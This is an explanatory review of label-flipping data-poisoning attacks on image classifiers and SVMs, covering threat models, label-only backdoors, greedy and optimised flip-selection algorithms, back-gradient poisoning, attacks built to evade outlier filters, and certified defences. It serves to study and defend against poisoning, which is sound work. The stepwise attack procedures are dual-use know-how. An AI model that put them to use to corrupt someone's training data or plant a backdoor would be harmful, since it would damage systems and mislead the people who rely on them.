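# Label-flipping attacks on deep image classifiers and what undefended results can show

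## What a label-flipping attack is and how its strength is measured

In a label-flipping attack, an attacker changes some of the labels in a machine-learning system's training data and nothing else. An image classifier learns to name what a picture shows from labeled examples. If an attacker relabels enough photographs of dogs as "fish" before training, the classifier will make mistakes it would not otherwise make. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which covers any tampering with training data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both.

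Researchers developed label-flipping attacks against support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, in 2011. They extended the attacks to deep neural networks, the many-layered models that now do most image recognition, much later. It is hard to establish how much damage a given number of flips can do, because nobody can try every way of choosing which labels to flip.

The training set consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label, one of K classes. The attacker picks a new list of labels ỹ that differs from the original list y in at most r places, and the model's owner then trains on the images and ỹ in the ordinary way. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack in these terms. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via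 Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) explicitly adds the condition that the learner does not know which labels have changed. The number r is the flip budget, which papers also give as a share of the training set, r/n.

Choosing ỹ well is a two-level problem because the attacker searches over lists of labels but must train a model on each list to see its effect. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) writes the attack in this form and notes that trying every possibility is infeasible beyond one or two flips. For example, a two-class training set of 1,800 images allows about 1.6 million ways to flip two labels and more than 10⁵² ways to flip 23. Practical attacks on deep networks therefore use shortcuts, and when one shortcut fails, a better one may still succeed.

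### Who can change the labels, and what the attacker knows

The people who label a training set often have no control over its images. Organisations that need large training sets automate and outsource their curation, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. One of the two cases in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) is crowd-sourcing, where anonymous workers label pictures for a small fee. ImageNet's more than 14 million images were labelled this way, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Honest workers also make mistakes, so colluding workers could hide wrong labels among the ordinary errors. A commercial labelling supplier could do the same on a larger scale.

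The other case is knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model that someone else has shared. Even a developer who owns every image may take every label from the teacher. Distillation also gives the attacker slightly more freedom, because a teacher can output a mixture (70% deer, 30% truck), while a crowd worker has to name one class.

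The formal definition lets the attacker flip any r labels in the dataset, whereas a crowd worker can mislabel only the images they are shown.

Most authors are generous about knowledge as well. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm and the entire clean training set, on the old principle that security should not rest on secrecy. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, hand over the test set too, and their reason is sensible: someone who wants a particular item misclassified obviously knows which item it is. (In both papers the attacker adds new training points instead of relabelling old ones, but the same assumptions recur in work on label flips.)

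An attacker with full knowledge is usually called white-box, one with partial knowledge grey-box, and one who can only query the model black-box. Jha and colleagues first assume an attacker who knows the user's images and network design, then show that their method still works when that knowledge is incomplete. A white-box attack is useful to a defender who wants to know the worst case. It is a poorer guide to how likely an attack is, because an outsider might never find the flips that a white-box search finds.

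### Three goals

With the same r flips an attacker can pursue quite different ends, and each end has its own measure of success.

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. The attacker prepares one poisoned list of labels, the owner trains one model on it, and that model's average error measures the attack's strength. Steinhardt and colleagues liken this to a denial-of-service attack. The overall drop in accuracy is also a weakness for the attacker, because an owner who keeps a trustworthy test set will notice it.

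Often the attacker wants to change a single prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider decisions such as who receives a loan or parole, where one wrong answer harms a person even if the model is accurate on average. The natural measure is the number of flips it takes to change that prediction, and the model may stay accurate on everything else. In a per-image attack, researchers repeat this process for every test image, with a new set of flips each time.

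The remaining goal is a label-only backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The attacker wants the model to behave normally on clean images and to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Jha and colleagues therefore maximise the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class plus λ times the accuracy on clean images, where λ is a weight. Flipping labels can plant this response even though no training image contains the trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports a success rate of 99.7% on triggered images from one class after 1,500 flips among 50,000 labels.

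A score on one of these measures cannot be converted into a score on another. A network with a working backdoor can score almost as well as a clean one on ordinary test images, so a test for indiscriminate damage would not detect the backdoor.

### Image sets and training set-ups

Four image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and MNIST 1/7 keeps only the ones and sevens. Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish that Koh and Liang (2017) extracted from ImageNet for *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They chose these animals because the two look so different. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including trucks, deer, dogs and cats.

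| Image set | Classes | Training images | Test images | Flips in a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 600 |
| MNIST 1/7 | 2 | 13,007 | 2,163 | 130 |
| Dogfish | 2 | 1,800 | 600 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

A raw flip count means little without these sizes. One hundred flips is 5.6% of Dogfish but only 0.2% of CIFAR-10.

Which layers learn from the poisoned labels matters just as much. The lower layers of a deep network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class. With frozen features, the lower layers are trained beforehand and only the final layer learns from the possibly poisoned labels. Koh and Liang did this for Dogfish with Inception v3, a large pretrained network, and note that it amounts to logistic regression on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues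 also froze the features in the undefended MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish networks they attacked in 2020.

In end-to-end training, every layer learns from the poisoned labels. Dey and Islam, for example, train a 32-layer network from scratch, making 200 passes over CIFAR-10 in each run.

When the features are frozen, a flip can only shift a linear boundary through a fixed set of points. Refitting that boundary is quick, so an attacker can test many flips. In end-to-end training, flips can also change the features, and each test requires a full training run. Because the starting weights are random, the same poisoned labels can lead to different predictions from one run to the next; Jha and colleagues average their results over ten runs.

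A whole network can also memorise labels that a linear layer could not. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with no training error. A flip count from frozen features therefore describes a linear classifier on good features, and the count for the same architecture trained end to end could be higher or lower.

### Counting flips: a worked case

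Suppose a model has five training images, each labeled 0 or 1, and predicts class 1 for a particular test image when a weighted sum of those labels is at least 0.5. The least-squares classifier that Rosenfeld and colleagues fit to frozen features makes predictions this way, with weights that depend on the images and not on the labels. If the weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 0.90, so the model correctly predicts class 1.

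An attacker wants to push the sum below 0.5, and changing a label from 1 to 0 removes its weight from the sum. The table shows how the sum changes when the attacker flips labels in two different orders, one starting with the largest weight and the other starting with 0.15 and working upwards.

| Flips so far | Largest weight first | Starting from 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
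| 2 | 0.35, prediction changes | 0.55 |
| 3 | | 0.30, prediction changes |

No single flip is enough, since even the largest weight brings the sum down only to 0.60. The prediction survives one flip and no more. A researcher who had run only the attack that starts from 0.15 would have recorded a success at three flips and could have correctly concluded that the prediction survives at most two. Taking that upper bound as the true figure would overstate the model's robustness. Four of the ten possible pairs of flips change the prediction, so even a pair chosen at random succeeds 40% of the time.

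A certificate gives a lower bound on the same number by proving that no choice of flips within some budget changes the prediction. If we know that the sum is 0.90 and that no weight exceeds 0.30, we can prove that one flip is harmless, which is the exact answer in this case. We could not prove this if we knew only the sum and that no weight exceeds 0.45, because 0.90 − 0.45 falls below the threshold.

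For any one model and any one test image, then:

*flips certified as harmless ≤ flips the prediction truly survives ≤ flips used by a successful attack, minus one*

With the crude certificate and the poor attack, the toy case gives 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 2. With the better certificate and the better attack, it gives 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1, so the two bounds determine the middle term. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call a certificate "exact" only if it equals the middle term. They also prove that flipping the largest contributions first is the optimal attack on extremely wide two-class networks under strong regularisation. In most other models, the weights change as the model refits after each flip, so this attack is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

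Researchers usually report the share of test images still classified correctly at a given budget of r label flips. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly with a proof that up to r flips can't change the prediction. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after every attack tried. True robust accuracy lies between the two and is seldom known.

The gaps on either side vary from model to model, which makes comparisons unreliable. Sabanayagam and colleagues make this point about inexact certificates, whose looseness differs between architectures, but it applies equally to attacks. If model A keeps 70% of its accuracy under some attack and model B keeps 60%, A may be more robust, or the attack may be closer to the worst case for B than for A.

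### Many poisoned sets or one

Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked each of the 600 Dogfish test images separately, with its own list of label flips. They report that, with at most 23 flips per image, they could change an undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of the images. That figure is not the error rate of a single poisoned model, because a model trained with the flips for one image might classify most of the others correctly.

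A second test image in the toy case shows how much per-image accuracy can differ from accuracy under an indiscriminate attack. Suppose this image belongs to class 0, and the same five training labels have weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for it. The sum is 0.40, so the model is right again. The model misclassifies this image only if the fifth label is flipped from 0 to 1. Misclassifying the first image takes two flips among the other four labels, and flipping the fifth only pushes that image further into class 1. An attacker with a budget of two flips can therefore cause either error, so the per-image accuracy is 0%. Causing both errors with one poisoned set would take three flips, so any set within the budget leaves at least one image correctly classified, and the accuracy under an indiscriminate attack is 50%.

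In a per-image attack, the attacker chooses the worst ỹ separately for each image, and the researcher then averages the results. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker must choose one ỹ that makes the average as low as possible. An average of separate minima can't exceed the minimum of the average, so for any given model and budget, per-image accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under an indiscriminate attack, provided both attacks are the best possible.

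Sabanayagam and colleagues measured the gap exactly, though for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, rather than for image classifiers. They considered an attacker who could flip four labels in a two-class citation graph with 20 labelled nodes. No prediction was provably safe when the attacker could choose different flips for each test node, but more than 40% of predictions stayed the same for every architecture they plotted when the attacker had to use one poisoned set for all test nodes. Both calculations are exact for the very wide networks they consider, so the difference comes from the attacker's freedom and not from approximation error.

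Evidence on Dogfish itself is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Steinhardt and colleagues trained a support vector machine on it after filtering out outliers using the true centre of each class. They found at most 4% test error under the attacks they tried, even when the attacker had added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. This does not contradict the per-image result, because their model had an idealised defence and faced added points instead of flipped labels. It does show that results described as "attacks on Dogfish" can differ greatly.

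### What an undefended baseline bounds

An undefended baseline is the accuracy that a normally trained model keeps under a stated attack and flip budget. By the ordering above, it is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy against that kind of attacker, and a better attack can only lower it. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their own attacks on the undefended networks as "quite rudimentary" and expect others to improve on them. If the baseline is 1%, the true robust accuracy is between 0% and 1%, but if a weak attack gives a baseline of 90%, the true figure could be almost anywhere from 0% to 90%.

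A defended classifier can be more accurate under attack than the undefended baseline. A defence changes how training labels affect predictions, so flips that ruin the undefended model may have little effect on the defended one. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention an extreme case, a classifier that ignores its training labels and always gives the same answer. On Dogfish it would score 50% under any flip budget. Although nobody would want to use this classifier, it is more accurate under attack than an undefended network whose accuracy has fallen below 1%.

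The baseline also does not guarantee that a defence will help. A defence can reduce accuracy and give the attacker a new target. When Steinhardt and colleagues let their outlier filter estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to, an attacker adding 30% poisoned points could corrupt the filter and raise the error on MNIST 1/7 to 40%. Koh and colleagues warn for the same reason that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security. An upper bound on a defended model's robustness requires an adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind and tested by retraining the model with the defence in place, while a lower bound requires a certificate for the same defended model.

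## Attacks on linear classifiers, 2011 to 2018

Research on label flipping grew out of concern about spam filters and malware detectors, which often learn from labels that their users supply. Someone with an account on a shared spam filter can report ordinary mail as spam, and the filter will learn from the report. The first attacks targeted support vector machines (SVMs).

An SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary and prefers a boundary with a wide margin on either side. It gives each input x a score f(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the class. With labels written as +1 and −1, training finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

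*½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))*

The first term favours a wide margin. The second is the hinge loss, which is 0 for an example well inside the correct side, 1 for one exactly on the boundary, and larger for one on the wrong side. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. An SVM can produce a curved boundary with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The boundary is then flat in a different space defined by the kernel. Many of the experiments below use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary bend easily around individual training points.

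### Random flips and chosen flips

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, compared random flips with flips chosen by an attacker. Their attack generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that causes the highest test error. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, refined this attack and explained that it tends to flip examples that an SVM trained on clean labels classifies correctly by a wide margin. These examples have no influence on the boundary while their labels are right, but mislabelling them pulls the boundary towards them. The attack also coordinates the flips in the two classes to rotate the boundary as far as possible.

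The 2011 paper also proposed a defence that corrects the table of kernel similarities the SVM uses in training. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tested it in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. The corrected SVM coped with random flips, but they report that it "still greatly suffers" from their own attack.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wrote down the problem that an ideal attacker would solve. In the notation used above, with true labels y, poisoned labels ỹ and a flip budget of r, it is:

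*choose ỹ to maximise Σ ℓ(y, f_ỹ(x)) over the test set,*

*where f_ỹ minimises γ Σᵢ ℓ(ỹᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖² over the training set,*

*and ỹ differs from y in at most r places.*

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and γ is a constant with the same role as C. The attacker controls the upper level and the model's owner controls the lower one.

Each flip can move the decision boundary and so change which flip would do the most damage next. Ranking the labels once, with a classifier trained on the clean labels, therefore misses the combined effect of the flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search for the most damaging set of 20 flips among 300 labels, which has more than 7 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

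They solved an easier problem instead, in five steps:

1. They replace the test loss with a quantity that the attacker can compute from the training set. They look for a poisoned training set S′ on which the clean classifier f_S has a high loss and the retrained classifier f_S′ has a low one. In symbols, they minimise g(S′, f_S′) − g(S′, f_S), where g is the weighted loss on a dataset plus the penalty ‖f‖². A classifier that fits such labels well must have moved a long way from the clean one, so it should also do badly on test data.
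2. They copy every training example and give the copy the opposite label, which makes 2n examples. Each has a variable q, equal to 1 if the example belongs to the poisoned set and 0 if it does not. The attacker must pick exactly one example from each pair and may pick at most r of the flipped copies.
3. They let q take any value between 0 and 1, so that the choice becomes continuous.
4. They alternate between two standard problems. With q fixed, finding the classifier is ordinary SVM training on weighted examples. With the classifier fixed, finding q is a linear programme. Neither step can increase the quantity they are minimising, and the process usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds.
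5. They flip the labels whose flipped copies have the largest values of q, up to the budget.

When every flip counts equally towards the attacker's limit, the linear programme reduces to ranking the examples. In the first round, the algorithm picks the examples that the clean SVM classifies most confidently. In later rounds, it adjusts the ranking as the boundary moves. The procedure takes about three seconds on 300 examples. It does not guarantee the best set of flips, because it optimises a substitute for the test loss and the alternation can stop at a suboptimal solution.

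### How many flips it took

On synthetic data, an attack that flipped 20 of 100 training labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% in one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% in another. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert then trained on 200 examples from each of ten real datasets and recorded the share of labels they had to flip before the test error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for four of the datasets. "Furthest first" is a simple rule that flips the examples furthest from the clean boundary.

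| Dataset | Kernel | Random flips | Furthest first | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | linear | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| acoustic | RBF | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| covtype | linear | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| covtype | RBF | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna | linear | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| dna | RBF | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| letter | linear | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| letter | RBF | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |

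With the RBF kernel, the optimised attack needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets, and on five of them it needed to flip less than 10% of the labels. The lowest figure was 2.2% on covtype, which is only four or five flips, but the clean classifier was already wrong more than a third of the time there, so the attack had to reduce its accuracy by less.

The linear results are less favourable to the optimised attack. On four of the ten datasets, furthest first, which requires no optimisation, reached 50% error with fewer flips than the optimised attack. Testing only the optimised attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness on those four datasets.

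Percentages measured on a few hundred examples may also be a poor guide to a dataset as large as MNIST, at least when the classifier is flexible. For RBF SVMs, the share of labels that had to be flipped rose with the size of the training set. On the a9a dataset, it was 7.7% with 100 examples, 12.0% with 200 and 14.1% with 300. For linear SVMs, the share stayed roughly constant.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared four optimised attacks on five real datasets, using 500 training examples. One attack was a revised version of the 2012 method, and another was derived from the 2011 method. A new attack treated the labels as continuous numbers and followed the gradient of the loss, and the fourth searched for clusters of flips that do more damage together than separately. With 20% of labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error to close to 50%, while random flips and flips chosen by simple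 distance rules hardly reached 30%. The cluster search was usually the strongest but by far the slowest, and on two datasets faster methods did about as well.

In the same experiments, flipping 10% of the labels in one synthetic dataset raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. The experiments weaken the case theorists had made for bounded kernels such as the RBF, which limit how far one extreme input can distort the model. An attacker who flips labels doesn't need extreme inputs, and a flexible boundary may be easier to damage.

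### A greedy attack

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a more direct search. Their attacker has a separate validation set, drawn from the same source as the training and test data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Flip one training label, retrain the classifier and measure its loss on the validation set. Undo the flip and repeat for every other label.
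2. Make permanent the flip that caused the highest loss.
3. Repeat the search over the remaining labels, keeping the earlier flips in place, until the budget runs out.

Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs, compared with more than 5 × 10²⁰ for an exhaustive search. Unlike a fixed ranking, this method accounts for how the classifier responds to each flip. It can still miss two flips that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

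Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with hinge loss on three datasets, training on 100 examples and averaging over ten random splits. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 on BreastCancer (medical records), 6.0 on MNIST 1/7 and 4.5 on Spambase (emails). The MNIST classifier was trained on less than 1% of the 13,007 available training images, so it had far less clean data to outweigh the flips than a classifier trained on all of them.

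### Why convex training helps the attacker

Both attacks depend on the convexity of the owner's SVM training objective. A convex objective is shaped like a bowl, so a solver that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest value from any starting point. An attacker who knows the data and the training method can therefore accurately predict the classifier the owner will get from any list of labels.

Because the owner's training always reaches the minimum, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert can merge the two levels of the problem by including that training in the attacker's minimisation and solving it exactly in each round. Paudice and colleagues use the same property to compare flips. Retraining takes little compute, and a difference in validation loss reflects the flip rather than chance variation between training runs.

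Convexity makes the lower-level problem of training the classifier easy, but choosing which labels to flip is still a combinatorial problem. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the full problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. With deep networks, the lower level is hard too, because the training loss has many local minima and each training run takes a lot of computation. On the full MNIST training set, the greedy search would need about 36 million training runs to choose 600 flips.

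### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues also proposed a defence, which assumes that a damaging flip usually leaves an example with a different label from those around it. If the attacker flips an example far from the boundary, most nearby examples will still have the correct label. For each training example, the defender finds the k nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least a threshold η, the defender gives the example that label. In the main experiments η was 0.5, so with two classes every example took the majority label of its neighbours.

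With 20% of labels flipped, the relabelling defence brought the error back to about its clean level on BreastCancer and Spambase, and to slightly above it on MNIST 1/7. When there was no attack, the defence slightly reduced accuracy because it also relabelled some genuine examples where the classes overlap. Raising η reduced this loss but let more malicious flips through. The defender also needed a small trusted validation set to choose k.

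Paudice and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it could flip most of the labels in a tight group of similar examples, so that the flipped labels formed the majority. The defence could then even change the group's remaining correct labels to match. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated flips to future work, so their results do not show how the defence would fare against an adaptive attack. Later researchers returned to nearest-neighbour checks, applying them to features from modern networks.

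### A bound on the average loss

Steinhardt and colleagues sought a guarantee against every attack on a defender who removes outliers and then trains an SVM. Their "sphere" filter discards examples too far from the centre of their class. Their "slab" filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

The attacker in this paper adds new examples equal to a fraction ε of the clean data and chooses both their inputs and their labels. For any weights θ, define

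*U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × (highest loss on any example the filter allows)*

The owner picks the weights that minimise the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. That minimum can't exceed the total loss at any other θ, which can't exceed U(θ), whatever the attacker added. The smallest value of U is therefore an upper bound on the total loss under every possible attack. Because no example has a negative loss, it is also an upper bound on the loss on the clean examples alone. U is easy to minimise because it is convex. The worst examples found during the minimisation also form a candidate attack, so the defender can compare the bound with damage that an attacker can actually do.

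A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 implies an error rate of at most 7%. Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST 1/7 and 10% on Dogfish when the filters use the true class centres and the attacker adds 30% poisoned data. The highest error they found with an actual attack was the 4% mentioned earlier. Text was much easier to attack. Adding only 3% poisoned data to IMDB, a set of film reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter.

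These certificates are weaker than the proofs of robustness described in the previous section. They assume that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data and that the filter removes little important clean data. They also depend on the class centres. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the datasets remained certifiably resilient to additions of up to 5%. At 30%, the attacker could move a centre to one side, which rotated the slab and let in examples it would otherwise have excluded. The error on Dogfish then reached 22%.

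The guarantee does not transfer directly to label flipping, because a flip removes a correctly labelled example as well as adding a mislabelled one, and the bound covers only additions. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a simple, similar attack that adds copies of clean examples with the opposite label. It was much weaker than their main attack, which could use any inputs the filter allowed.

### Attacks built to evade the filters

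In 2018, Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three removed, respectively, examples with a high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter discarded 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially against every filter.

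Koh and colleagues place many poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal to a filter that detects isolated points. To evade the sphere and slab filters, they choose only inputs that those filters would accept. They also proved that placing the examples close together need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM. If the filter is fixed and its accepted region is convex for each class, copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set could.

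Convexity also helped with speed. One of their attacks first picks bad weights for the owner's model to learn, then solves for poisoned examples that make those weights minimize the training loss. On the Enron email dataset, this attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for an attack that repeatedly adjusted its examples by following the gradient.

With 3% added data, the strongest attacks raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. Error rose less on the image datasets, from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly at all on MNIST 1/7, which agrees with the earlier certificates. The Dogfish attacker could also set the 2,048 network features of each poisoned example to any values, even ones no photograph would produce. The evidence that these filters fail is therefore much stronger for text than for images.

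In all of these attacks, the attacker controls the inputs as well as the labels, whereas the attacks of Biggio, Xiao, Paudice and their colleagues change only labels. Koh and colleagues also tried a variant of the 2012 label-flipping attack, in which the attacker took test examples, flipped their labels and added them to the training data. It was significantly less effective, and they concluded that an attacker seems to need control of the inputs to do great damage through such filters. This result is somewhat reassuring about label flipping, but it covers only overall accuracy under one variant of one attack on linear models.

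Later papers doubted that filters would work any better on deep networks. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle because the filter relies on data, and often on a model, that the attacker may already have corrupted. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which presents an attack that makes small changes to training images, tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10. On average, 248 of every 500 images the filter removed were poisoned, compared with about 200 if images had been removed at random. The paper also argues that relabelling defences like that of Paudice and colleagues suit only simple models or weak attacks, but its experiment did not test relabelling or flipped labels.

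### An average bound and a single image

Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an earlier attack on Dogfish, by Koh and Liang, targeted specific test images rather than overall error. The certificate from Steinhardt and colleagues does not protect against such attacks. Even if its 10% bound applied exactly to the 600 Dogfish test images, it would allow any 60 of them to be misclassified, including a particular fish that an attacker wants classified as a dog.

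A per-image attack could succeed on all 600 images while each model's error stayed at or below 10%. Ruling out any mistake would require a bound on the error rate below 1 in 600, or about 0.17%.

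## Why deep networks were little tested, 2016 to 2020

By 2018, researchers had spent seven years refining label-flipping attacks on support vector machines and other simple classifiers. Deep networks had become the standard method for image recognition, but hardly anyone had tried the attacks on them. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote their own simple attacks to use on two undefended networks, citing a "dearth of existing work" on label flipping for deep networks. In *BadLabel* (2024), Zhang, Song and colleagues likewise describe earlier label-flipping attacks as limited to simple linear models and two-class tasks. Even the 2020 attacks roughly fit that description, since they targeted two-class networks with frozen features.

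The gap is also visible in surveys of the field. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) tabulates poisoning attacks and ticks those that apply to deep networks. Its entry for label flips, which covers the work of Biggio, Xiao, Paudice and their colleagues, has no tick, while many attacks that alter images do. Zhao and colleagues list poisoning methods for deep learning by year. Their list of attacks with trigger patterns starts in 2017, and their list of label-flipping attacks starts in 2021. The 2021 entry for image classification is an experiment with random labels, in which no attacker chose the flips. The first entry with chosen flips against an image classifier is the backdoor method that Jha and colleagues published in 2023. (The list omits the 2020 attacks.)

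None of these authors explains why deep networks were little tested. Several wrote that attacks on them took a lot of computation, that the networks seemed resilient, or that attackers seldom control labels. Any link between those remarks and the missing experiments is an inference.

### The cost of differentiating through training

Huang, Geiping and colleagues wrote in *MetaPoison* (2020) that researchers generally considered the two-level poisoning problem intractable for deep models. The paper is about attacks that alter images, but an attacker who flips labels faces the same difficulty.

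Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain where the cost comes from. An attacker wants to know how a small change to a training example x affects the loss L on a validation set. The example affects L only through the weights w that training produces, so:

*effect of x on L = (effect of x on w) × (effect of w on L)*

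The second factor is easy to compute. The first is hard because w is the result of a whole training run. For a convex model, the gradient of the training loss is zero at the minimum, and it must still be zero after x changes slightly and the owner retrains. The first factor can therefore be found by solving a system of linear equations. With p weights, solving it directly takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². A network with 450,000 weights would need a matrix of about 200 billion entries. Faster methods avoid writing out the matrix, but they still assume that training has converged almost exactly, and people usually stop training a deep network before that point.

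Muñoz-González and colleagues instead used back-gradient optimisation, a technique that other researchers had developed for tuning training settings. It treats training as a finite series of steps and differentiates through each one in reverse:

1. Train the model for T steps. Each step changes the weights from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the training loss and η is the step size.
2. Compute dw, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final weights, and set dx to zero.
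3. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, subtract η·dw·(∂g/∂x) from dx and η·dw·(∂g/∂w) from dw.
4. Recover the previous weights by running the update backwards, which avoids storing every intermediate version of the model.
5. After the last backward step, dx gives the direction in which changing x raises the validation loss. Move x that way and start again.

The running time grows in proportion to T, the number of training steps. For the spam, malware and digit classifiers, a short run of 60 to 200 steps was enough to estimate the gradient.

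In this attack, the attacker picks a wrong label at the start, keeps it fixed and then optimises the image, so it is not a label-flipping attack. Pixels suit this method because they can change gradually, whereas a label can only switch from one class to another. Zhang, Song and colleagues name this as the obstacle to optimising labels directly.

The attack worked on small models. In a test on the Spambase emails with 100 clean training examples, it raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units reached 25%. On a malware dataset, that network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

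Muñoz-González and colleagues got a different result with a convolutional network, the standard design for images, that had more than 450,000 weights. They trained every layer on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, plus ten poisoned images. The error rose slightly, but not significantly, and randomly flipped labels had no substantial effect. In the same setting, the attack raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while the error with random flips was 2.1%.

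They concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, "at least in this simple case", to poisoning of less than 1% of the data. They called the lack of a fuller evaluation the main limitation of their work. Huang and colleagues quoted the conclusion three years later without the words "a very small fraction of", which made it sound more general.

In 2018, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues read the same small literature in the opposite way. They wrote in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that researchers had rarely studied the poisoning of deep networks, but that the few existing studies showed these networks failing catastrophically. The main result they cited was an 11% loss of accuracy reported by Steinhardt and colleagues. That matches the result for the IMDB film reviews, which used a support vector machine, not a deep network.

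By 2020, attacks that alter images no longer required a prohibitive amount of computation. Huang and colleagues differentiated through only two training steps at a time, rather than the roughly 100,000 in a full run. To make the poisoned images work on more than one network, they averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted these from new random weights. Preparing 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images took about six hours on a graphics processor, and the images could fool networks that the victim trained from scratch.

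The compute required is therefore a plausible reason for the lack of attacks on end-to-end training, particularly since the attacker must also choose among discrete labels. It is a poor explanation for the lack of attacks on frozen features, because refitting a final layer takes little compute. Koh and Liang had already studied Dogfish that way in 2017, and researchers could have applied the 2012 attack on support vector machines to the same features.

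### Networks that memorise random labels and still generalise

Two well-known experiments with random labels seemed to point in opposite directions.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with a random class and trained standard networks on the result, without adjusting the training settings. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network fitted 100% of the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Inception v3 fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

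They also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, giving each label the same probability of being replaced. The networks again fitted every training label, right or wrong, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that probability increased.

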